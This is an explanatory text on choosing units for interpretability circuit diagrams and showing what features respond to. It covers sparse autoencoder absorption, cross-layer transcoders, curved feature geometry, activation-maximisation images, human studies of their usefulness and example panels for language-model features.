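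To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a first. The first had 49,152 features from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and the second learned to approximate each one by combining about four simpler parts from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts are informative, but they account for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so they don't fully describe features like the Einstein one.

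### Different dictionaries, different units

If a small dictionary were simply a coarser version of a large one, authors could choose a dictionary's size as a mapmaker chooses a scale. Leask and colleagues tested whether it is by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations had supplied something missing, while one that worsened it mostly duplicated what was already there.

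A larger dictionary can split a smaller one's features into more specific ones, and it can also add features that the smaller one lacks. In a dictionary of 1,536 features for GPT-2 Small, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 22% higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 13% higher. A diagram that uses a small dictionary to avoid splitting will therefore leave out some concepts.

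Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task, but they have no rule for finding it. They tested only two fairly small models. Dictionaries of the same size can differ a lot between training runs, so the main path of a diagram should be redrawn with at least one other dictionary. A box that appears with only one dictionary is weak evidence for a separate step in the model.

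### General features with gaps

In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". A feature specific to "short" fires instead. They call this absorption, because the specific feature has taken over a case that the general one would otherwise cover.

The "short" feature's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's does. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off made the model less likely to give S as the first letter, but had little effect when the team had already removed the "starts with S" part from it.

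The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the word "short" contains both at strength 1. A dictionary with a separate feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, so its penalty is 2. A dictionary whose "short" feature points halfway between the two directions needs one activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. Both reconstruct the word perfectly, so the lower penalty favors the second.

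Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy experiment with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption affected that pair but not the other two.

In a diagram, absorption looks like a missing step. On a prompt about the word "short", the "starts with S" box would be absent, and a reader could conclude that the model ignores the first letter. Example panels do not reveal the problem because they show only inputs where the feature fires. To find the gaps, the author has to compare the feature with a linear probe on inputs where the feature should fire.

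Some splits are easier to handle. Another dictionary for the same model has one feature for words that start with a lowercase l and another for words that start with a capital L. An author can easily find both and group them. With absorption, the missing cases look arbitrary, and each may belong to a different feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, with more in larger and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, since it included only cases where the general feature did not activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominated. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, added ways to detect partial absorption and absorption by several features at once.

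The main proposed remedy is a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls. It learns several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. For instance, the first 1,000 features have to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 4,000, and then all 16,000. If m stands for each of these sizes in turn, training minimises

Σₘ ‖h − (reconstruction from the first m features)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

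Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 features and "short" is not. If the general feature does not fire on "short", the smallest dictionary misses a direction of length 1, which adds 1 to the error. Absorption reduces the penalty by only about 0.59λ, so it no longer lowers the total loss unless λ is larger than about 1.7.

This encourages general features to keep firing and lets a diagram's author choose between levels. But someone still has to choose the level sizes, and two features in the same level can still absorb each other. Ameisen and colleagues say only that Matryoshka dictionaries may help. The "during" test would be a good check, because a general "say 'during'" feature in the first level should be active on all twelve prompts.

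### One box for many layers

A single cross-layer transcoder feature can replace a long chain of boxes. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a path of length 7 of only Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduces these to features in layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output was 3.7 steps long with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

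The shorter graph is easier to read. It is also less fragile, because one missing feature in a long chain makes it impossible to trace the path further back.

But in the longer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and from then on the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, because an early Copenhagen feature writes directly to the later layers. Once that feature is active, its contributions to those layers are fixed, and changes to the Denmark feature in between can't affect them.

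Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes the cross-layer graph unfaithful only if the original model has the same exchange. The separate transcoders are substitutes too, and their training could have produced the exchange. One test would be to suppress the Denmark features in a middle layer of the original model and measure the Copenhagen features in later layers. If they weaken, the diagram should show a Copenhagen box and a Denmark box with arrows in both directions, and a note that the arrows run through successive layers. If nobody has run this test, the legend should say that the Copenhagen box may hide later steps.

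Averaging over positions has a similar effect. The circuits in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* have one node for each feature in a layer, averaged over all the patches the model divides an image into. This keeps the diagrams small but hides where in the image a feature is active. One early feature in that study detects L-shaped corners only if they line up with the patch grid, and an averaged node can't show this.

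### Quantities on a curve

All the dictionary features so far have been single directions, which can only be more or less active. Some quantities don't fit this format. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the activations for the days of the week form a circle in calendar order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

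Some two-dimensional patterns can be drawn as more than one node. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. The circle of days of the week counts as irreducible because neither kind of split works well.

Sparse autoencoders split such a circle into separate features. Two features could cover its plane, but both would have to be active for most points, so the sparsity penalty favours using more features, each for one section of the circle. The resulting diagram has separate boxes for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and doesn't show that the days have an order.

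The order matters for arithmetic. On a circle with seven evenly spaced days, each step is a turn of about 51 degrees, so "two days after" is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. A diagram with a separate box for each day would need a rule for every pairing of a starting day and a number of days. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use them for this kind of problem.

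To find these shapes, Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary features with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. An author can do the same with any set of boxes that seem to belong together.

The line-break study contains a more complicated curve. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track how many characters are already in the current line. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for this count, each active over a range. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them.

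The team then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation, and within them the averages formed a single twisting curve. When they replaced the part of the activation along these six directions with the average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line.

Storing the count on a curve is a good compromise. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 points distinguishable, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take up 150 dimensions. A curve keeps neighbouring counts close but distinct in far fewer dimensions. Although the counts lie on a curve, a linear probe predicted them with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). A good linear fit is therefore no evidence that the model stores the quantity on a straight line.

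A circuit diagram should show the character count as one node labelled "characters in this line", with a small plot inside or beside it. The simplest plot has the count on the horizontal axis and shows the activation of each of the ten features as a curve with one peak, with a vertical line marking the current prompt's count. It needs no projection and shows how the features divide the range of counts.

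If the argument depends on the geometry, the author should plot the average activations as dots, label some of them with their counts, and mark the directions of the ten features. Gurnee and colleagues used one panel for the first three dimensions and another for the next three. The caption should give the share of the variation that each panel shows.

A curve also lets the diagram show the operation. One attention head transforms the character count and the line width so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. An arrow labelled "match count to a slightly larger width" explains this better than dozens of arrows between separate features.

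Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra pieces that a dictionary creates. Their alternative takes a lot of work, though, because someone has to identify the quantity and study its geometry by hand. Automatic labels don't help much. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on openly available models, found that they often missed features' role in counting.

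Drawing a line through the points also implies that the positions between them have meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this for the days of the week, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, by moving an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's behaviour barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states.

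Engels and colleagues reported that an early time of day moves the activation towards the previous day and a late one towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the circle hardly affected the model's predicted hour, whereas moving it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In almost 50,000 excerpts of ordinary text that ended in a weekday, the activations clustered around the seven days, with empty space between the clusters.

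Days should therefore appear as seven labelled dots in a ring, without a line through them. This is consistent with the finding that models use the circle for arithmetic with whole days. The pattern was also weaker when the team moved activations in a late layer, so the caption has to name the layer. A line is easier to justify for the character count, because the dots are observed averages for 150 consecutive values. Gupta and colleagues also cite another 2026 paper, in which a model had a circular representation but did not use it for the computation. A neat shape in a plot therefore needs support from an intervention before it appears as a step in a circuit diagram.

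### A procedure for choosing and disclosing the unit

1. Write down the claim the figure has to support. Heads and layers suit claims about where something happens, and a probe direction suits a concept chosen in advance. For the steps behind one output, transcoder features are usually the best start. If the claim is about which weights implement a behaviour across many inputs, consider parameter decomposition.
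2. Redraw the main path with a second dictionary of a different size. If the first was a cross-layer transcoder, also try separate transcoders for each layer. Note which boxes disappear, split or merge.
3. Test each important label on new inputs where it ought to apply. Count the failures and check whether a more specific feature fired instead.
4. Look for boxes with similar directions and an obvious order, such as dates, numbers or positions. Plot them together, and replace them with one node if they form a curve that the model uses.
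5. Put the unit, its source and the results of these checks in the legend.

For the Copenhagen example, the legend could read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> Each box is one feature from a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. Height shows the layer the feature reads from. The "Copenhagen" feature was active on 17 of 20 more prompts that mention the city; on the other three, a feature for Danish football clubs was active instead. With separate transcoders for each layer, the "Copenhagen" box becomes a chain of seven boxes, and Copenhagen and Denmark features activate each other from layer 6 onwards. We have not tested whether the original model does the same.

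## Showing what an image feature responds to

Readers of a diagram need to know what its features respond to. A label such as "floppy ear" gives only the author's interpretation, so readers also need a picture to check it against. The picture can be a photograph that strongly activates the feature, or an image optimised to activate it. Optimised images leave out much of the clutter in photographs, but they are illegible without extra constraints, and each constraint changes what they show.

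### Computing an optimised image

Researchers call the technique activation maximisation. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. If a(x) is the quantity to maximise for an image x, each step is

new x = old x + η∇a(x)

The gradient ∇a(x) gives the rate at which a would rise with a small increase in each colour value of each pixel. The constant η sets the step size. The process usually runs for hundreds or thousands of steps.

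The objective is the quantity to maximise, and a caption should always name it. *Feature Visualization* lists several objectives, including one neuron at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer and an output class. The channel objective averages over all positions, so every extra copy of a pattern raises it. An image full of eyes therefore doesn't mean the channel detects groups of eyes.

For an output class, the author can maximise either the class's raw score (the logit) or its probability, which the network computes from the scores of all classes. Suppose a network has only two classes, cat and dog, and both have a logit of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the dog logit to 0 raises the probability of cat to 88% without adding any evidence for a cat. An image that maximises the probability of cat may therefore mostly remove signs of a dog instead of adding signs of a cat.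 *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising logits, which also gave better-looking images, but it leaves open whether the effect of rival classes explains the improvement.

### Why the plain version looks like noise

Without further constraints, the result is an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the unit responds to strongly. Traces of a recognisable object may appear after many steps, but the image remains mostly noise.

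The causes of this noise are only partly understood. One is that many networks shrink the image as they process it, by skipping positions or by keeping only the largest value in each small block. When the gradient passes back through these operations, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and every optimization step adds some of that pattern to the image. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes.

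The noise does make the unit fire, but readers learn little from it about how the unit behaves on photographs, which is what most figures are meant to explain.

### What each remedy imposes

**Frequency penalties** lower the objective when an image contains fine detail. One version penalises the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. This reduces noise, but it also penalises real edges. A sharp edge from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while a gradual change in ten steps of 0.1 adds only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The optimisation therefore favours soft edges even if the unit responds best to sharp ones.

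**Random transformations** shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step. A pattern that works only when it lines up with particular pixels stops working after a shift, so it doesn't build up. However, the picture also can't show when a feature really does depend on exact position. For instance, the optimised image for the vision-transformer feature that detects corners only when they line up with the patch grid probably wouldn't show that alignment.

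**Image parameterisation** changes how the computer stores the image during optimisation. The computer can store the strengths of wave patterns of different widths (the Fourier transform) instead of pixels, scaled so that broad patterns are easier to change than fine ones. Suppose a unit's activation is L + 3H, where L is the strength of a broad pattern and H that of a fine one. With a step size of 0.01, one step adds 0.01 to L and 0.03 to H. If the image is instead stored as u and v, with L = 10u and H = v, the activation is 10u + 3v, and the same step size adds 0.1 to u and 0.03 to v. L therefore rises by 1 and H by 0.03. The broad pattern grows about 33 times as fast as the fine one, although the unit is still more sensitive to the fine one.

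*Feature Visualization* combines this with a similar adjustment for colour, based on how colours vary together in the training images. The paper leaves open whether the new parameterisation only speeds up the optimisation or also leads to different images. These effects are hard to separate because activation was still rising when the researchers stopped.

This recipe worked less well on later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer and found that the resulting images contained, on average, far more fine detail (high frequencies) than photographs do. Their alternative, MACO, treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). It fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural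 images and optimises only the phases. This removes the need for a frequency penalty and leaves only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

People recognise objects mainly from phase, which MACO leaves free to vary. It takes the strength of each frequency from photographs, regardless of what the unit responds to. A unit that detects fine parallel stripes, for example, might respond most to an image with nearly all its strength at one frequency, which MACO can't produce. The natural balance of coarse and fine detail in MACO's images is therefore not evidence about the unit.

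MACO also makes parts of the image transparent if the optimisation hardly changed them. This directs attention to the parts that matter, but the legend has to explain what the opacity means.

**Learned priors** go further and restrict the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. The results can look like photographs, but both *Feature Visualization* and Fel and colleagues warn that it is then hard to tell which details came from the network under study and which from the generator. Such images are a poor choice for a figure that makes claims about one network.

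### Several images instead of one

A legible image may still show only one of the things that activate a unit. Optimising several images together, with a **diversity term** that penalises similarity between them, can reveal others. *Feature Visualization* bases the penalty on how similar the images' tables of channel activity are. To make each table, it multiplies the activations of every pair of channels at each position and sums each pair's products over the image. The table shows which channels are active together, regardless of where.

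Unit 143 in a middle layer of InceptionV1 shows why the diversity term is useful. A single optimised image contains eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has upward curves, so fur texture becomes the better guess. Photographs that activate the unit support this guess, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

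Pushing the images to differ can also add things unrelated to the unit, such as eyes. The images may not divide the unit's responses in a natural way. One set of images for a unit that responds to balls did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. An object that appears in only one of several images is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to it.

### Photographs, optimised images or both

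*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale from unconstrained optimisation, which produces noise, to searching a dataset, which can only return real images. Methods closer to dataset search produce more realistic images but bring back accidental correlations. If a unit detects dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most strongly will usually contain whole dogs' faces, so readers can't tell which part matters, whereas an optimised image might contain only eyes.

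An author with room for only one kind of picture should choose photographs if the claim concerns ordinary inputs, since photographs can also show weak and moderate responses. An optimised image can suggest which part of a photograph excites the unit.

It is best to show both but keep them separate, for instance in two labelled rows. If space is tight, as when the images illustrate the nodes of a weight diagram, the fuller panel can go in an appendix.

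### Activation grids

An optimised image can also depict what a layer detects in one photograph. At each position, the activations of the layer's channels together form a direction. An activation grid contains an optimised image for each position's direction, laid out to match the photograph. Over a dog's head, the cells might show ears, a snout and fur.

The basic grid is seriously misleading because optimisation makes every cell vivid, so a position where the layer barely responds looks as prominent as one where it responds strongly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* fixes this by making each cell's area proportional to the magnitude of its activation vector (the square root of the sum of the squared activations).

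The author has to make each cell's area proportional to the length at its position. If two positions have lengths of 100 and 25, the sides of their cells should be in a ratio of 2 to 1, which makes the areas 4 to 1. Scaling the sides by 4 to 1 would make the areas 16 to 1. Areas are hard to judge, so important cells also need printed numbers.

A large cell shows a strong response, but that response may have little influence on the network's answer. For example, the layer may respond strongly to grass behind the dog even if grass hardly affects the score for "Labrador". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* adds colours based on attribution to show influence. Each cell also blends everything the layer detects at that position. The same article's "semantic dictionary" separates the blend by listing the active channels at one position, strongest first, with an optimised image for each.

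### Comparing the processing of optimised images and photographs

All of these displays rely on the assumption that an optimised image accurately depicts what a unit responds to in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a check for this assumption in *Don't trust your eyes*. If an optimised image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do.

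They ran the check on the output units of an ordinary InceptionV1, because the class each unit should respond to is known. For ten randomly chosen classes, they used photographs that the network classified correctly and ten optimised images per class, made with the 2017 method. They then compared activations in each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers.

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the units in a layer by how strongly they fire on each of two images and measures how well the rankings agree. Two photographs of the same class provided an upper reference point, and two photographs of different classes provided a lower one. The team rescaled the result for optimised images as follows:

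score = (optimised vs same class − different classes) / (same class − different classes)

Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.50 for photographs of the same class, 0.30 for photographs of different classes, and 0.32 for an optimised image and photographs of its class. The score is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1, so the optimised image is only slightly closer to its own class than an unrelated photograph would be. (These numbers are invented.)

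Similarity scores were close to zero in roughly the first two-thirds of the network. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to optimised images of cats as to photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The scores were low even in middle layers, which earlier work had described as detecting parts of objects. Low scores in the earliest layers are less surprising, since an optimised cat can have different colours and edges from a real one. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the optimised images scored badly only because they look unusual. They repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which has no classes in common with the network's training data. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs from these datasets were still much more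 similar to one another than optimised images were to photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, though optimised images may be much further from the training photographs than either dataset is.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images, which is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports. Photographs of one class often share a background as well as an object, so an image of the object alone would lose some similarity by omitting the background. The check also covered only output units in one network, and hidden units or MACO images might score differently. Still, the result undermines the common practice of presenting an optimised image as a summary of how a network recognises a class.

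An image could also pass the check and still mislead readers. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. An optimised image of cows on grass could pass, yet lead readers to label the unit "cow" instead of "grass".

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when an optimised image is guaranteed to be informative. They treated a unit as a function f from images to activations between 0 and 1, and assumed an ideal method that finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. A reader has to use these images and values to predict f for other images.

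A reader can always guess halfway between the lowest and highest activations, and the error is then never more than half the range. According to the theorem, no strategy can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general. For every unit, there is another possible unit that has the same highest and lowest images but for which the reader's prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. A second theorem shows that readers can't even be sure whether an image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

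The following example, adapted from their proof, has only two pixels, p and q, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Image (p, q) | Unit A = 0.9p − 0.1q + 0.1 | Unit B = 0.1p − 0.9q + 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White, black (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Black, white (0, 1) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White, white (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Black, black (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Units A and B share the same most-activating and least-activating images, so perfectly optimised images of them would be identical. But unit A responds mostly to a white first pixel, while unit B responds mostly to a black second pixel. Both units are weighted sums, which are far simpler than the units deep inside a real network.

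The negative result also holds for networks trained to minimise their errors, and for functions that only rise or only fall as pixel values increase. The exceptions require very restrictive assumptions about f. If f is constant, or a straight line with a single input, the two extremes determine it. If f is known to change slowly between similar images, readers can sometimes tell whether an activation is nearer its maximum or its minimum.

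This worst-case result shows that misleading units are possible, but not how often training produces them, which Geirhos and colleagues leave open. Similarly, two units can respond alike to the few photographs that activate them most strongly and differ on others. The theorem is therefore a reason to show responses between the extremes with either kind of picture. Someone with access to a network can also deliberately alter it so that its optimised images mislead, which makes them unsuitable as the main evidence in an outside audit.

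### Experiments with people

Three experiments from 2020 to 2023 measured how much such pictures help people. In each, participants saw example images for a unit and chose which of two new images would activate it more strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Choice | Participants | No examples | Optimised images | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues (2020) | Two different photographs | 10 | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
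| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) | Two copies of one photograph, covered in different places | 323 online, plus 2 experts | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) | Two different photographs, nine networks | Over 1,900 online | Not part of the comparison | Lower than natural images wherever both were tested | About 80% |

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, intended photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised when they did better than optimised images. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts and laypeople did not differ significantly. In the same experiment, accuracy with a single strongly activating example was 73% for photographs and 64% for optimised images. With nine strongly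 and nine weakly activating examples, it rose to 91% and 72%.

The natural examples had an advantage in this task because the images participants had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how units respond to natural inputs. That is reasonable, but the task doesn't test the main argument for optimised images, which is that they isolate what causes a unit to respond.

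Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two versions of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covering a different place, and asked participants which version activated the unit more. People who understood what caused the activation should have known which square mattered. Seeing optimised images raised accuracy by only 7 percentage points over seeing no examples, and photographs helped about as much. Showing both kinds together gave no further gain, nor did blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch. Always choosing the version in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63% without any examples. The two experts who had designed the experiment scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

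The square had a fixed size, so it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and a more precise edit might have shown a larger benefit. Even so, the experiment does not support the claim that optimised images make causes clear to readers.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which tested 767 units. Newer and more accurate networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The 80% accuracy with photographs came from an easy version of the task, in which one image was among those that activated the unit most and the other among those that activated it least. Accuracy fell sharply when the difference in activation was smaller. A panel of extreme examples can therefore make readers overconfident about how a unit responds to ordinary inputs.

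These results do not contradict the theorem, because people's guesses can be right for many real units even though nothing guarantees it. Geirhos and colleagues found preliminary evidence about which units people guess well. Across 84 units, people did better when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimisation, which suggests a simpler function. The correlation was modest (−0.36), and a broader measure of simplicity was not related to people's scores.

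The experiments are several years old. They tested individual channels and other built-in units, not the dictionary features many researchers now prefer, and their optimised images came from versions of the 2017 method rather than MACO. More recent work has focused on measuring interpretability. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic scores for how clear a set of examples is and how many unrelated meanings it contains, along with user studies that compare these scores with people's judgements. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Optimised images raised accuracy by roughly 30 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, so their usefulness depends heavily on the task.

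Barez and colleagues also recommend measuring whether different people interpret an explanation the same way. In the experiment with covered photographs, agreement between participants was at most 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and people who saw optimised images were relatively inconsistent. An author who thinks the meaning of an optimised image is obvious should ask a few colleagues to describe the image before relying on it.

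### From a hypothesis to a label

The best argument for optimised images is that they help researchers form hypotheses. In the dog-fur example, a varied set of images suggested an explanation that was not apparent from the first image, and photographs then supported it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* adds that a feature can be useful to think about even if it is not a flawless detector. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend optimised images for exploration, but not for confirmation.

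A hypothesis about what a unit detects has to be tested on images that played no part in forming it. For the unit that might detect cows or grass, the author could collect photographs of cows on sand and of empty meadows, write down the expected responses, and then measure the actual ones. If the meadows reach 90% of the unit's maximum response and the cows on sand reach 10%, the label should be "grass", even if the cows in the optimised image look convincing.

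Edited photographs provide a stricter test because they change one thing at a time. If activation drops when the grass behind a cow is replaced with sand, this suggests that the feature responds to the grass, because the cow is unchanged. The edit can also leave visible seams or odd textures that affect the activation, so the author should compare it with an equally large edit that ought not to matter, such as replacing the sky.

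### A procedure for image features

1. **Name the unit and the objective.** Give the network, the layer and the channel or direction, and say whether the optimisation maximised one position, the average over all positions or a class score.
2. **Make several optimised images.** Start from different random noise and compute at least one set with a diversity term and one without. Keep the failures, or state how many images the figure leaves out. Print each image's activation as a multiple of the strongest photograph's, so readers can see how far it goes beyond ordinary inputs.
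3. **Add photographs at several activation levels.** One workable layout has nine of the strongest examples, then three drawn at random from around 75%, 50% and 25% of the maximum, and three with little or no activation. The middle rows can reveal a second meaning that never produces the strongest responses. Several participants in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues said that the weakest examples were important to their decisions.
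4. **Test the label on new photographs.** Include cases where the unit should stay silent, and print the number of correct predictions beside the label. If the photographs suggest two unrelated meanings, use both in the label or choose a different unit.
5. **State the settings.** *Feature Visualization* is a good model. Its standard recipe was 2,560 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.05, in a Fourier parameterisation with decorrelated colours. Each step padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 and cropped the padding. The number of steps deserves particular attention because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, there is no principled way to decide when to stop. If the author chose the stopping point because the image looked best there, the caption should say so.

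## Showing what a language-model feature responds to

Optimised images are made by changing pixels in small gradient steps. Words are discrete, so this method does not carry over directly to text, and diagrams of language models mostly rely on example panels instead. These panels are risky partly because they are easy to read, and a few similar snippets can convince readers of a wrong label.

### The parts of a panel

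*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), a paper about an open-source tool for drawing attribution graphs, describes the usual way to build a panel. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, record the feature's activation at every token, sort the activations into bins by strength, and show a few random texts from each bin. They usually add the output tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most.

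**The examples on which a feature fires most strongly** are typically the most informative, according to Hanna and colleagues, but these examples can hide the meaning that matters in a particular diagram. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". If the feature's panel showed only its strongest examples, readers would wonder why it was in a graph about basketball.

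**Examples between the maximum and zero** can fill this gap. The panel should show the feature's activation on the prompt in the diagram, so that readers know which examples are comparable. If the maximum is 10 and the activation on the prompt is 3, texts near 3 are better evidence than those near 10. Very weak activations are often polysemantic, so one odd text near zero is only weak evidence against a label.

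**Highlighting** shows where a feature fires but not why, and the cause may be several words earlier. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on words with no obvious connection. The surrounding text connects them, by either mentioning the same thing explicitly or referring to it with a word such as "this" or "former". Highlights are easiest to trust in the first layers, where attention has had few layers in which to move information between words.

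**Promoted and suppressed tokens** come from multiplying the vector that the feature writes by the output layer's vector for each token. Suppose the feature writes (2, −1), and the vectors for "are" and "is" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each unit of activation then adds 2 to the score for "are" and subtracts 1 from the score for "is". These numbers cover only the feature's direct effect, and an early feature may work mainly by activating later ones. A top ten can be listed for any feature, even if none of the tokens are meaningful. Ameisen and colleagues find these lists more meaningful for features in later layers.

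Even an accurate list of the tokens a feature promotes may not match the examples that activate it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 215 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B for which they had reliable descriptions of both the triggers and the effects on the output. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of the features. For 63.7%, the concepts were different but related, as with a feature that fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. For the remaining 7%, there was no clear link, as with a layer 0 feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A figure should therefore show whether a label like "tourism" describes the trigger or the effect.

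**An activation histogram** shows how often the feature fires at each strength. Suppose a feature is active on 50,000 tokens but reaches 80% of its maximum on only 100 of them. A panel limited to those 100 shows just 0.2% of the tokens that activate the feature. A histogram doesn't show what the activations mean. Two peaks may suggest two meanings, but activations with different meanings can also fall under the same peak.

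The histogram also helps with sampling. Random examples would nearly all be weak, because most activations are close to zero. Golimblevskaia and colleagues sort activations into 20 bins and weight each one by 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of activations in its bin. If one bin has 100,000 weak activations and another has 100 strong ones, the first example drawn is about twice as likely to be weak as strong, instead of 1,000 times as likely.

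### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The choice of dataset can matter as much as the choice of examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran Google's BERT language model on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: one of Quora questions, two from Wikipedia and one from online novels. BERT represents each sentence with 768 numbers in its final layer, and the team treated each number as a neuron.

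Among the Quora questions, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each set of examples looks like good evidence for a label, but the three labels are unrelated.

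To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were strong examples or random ones. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons but for only 4 of 29 random sets, so the strong examples clearly had something in common. However, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, and random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons (27 of 33).

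Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one dataset may be far from those in another. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, people see patterns too easily. One annotator reported 56 patterns per 100 sets and another 160.

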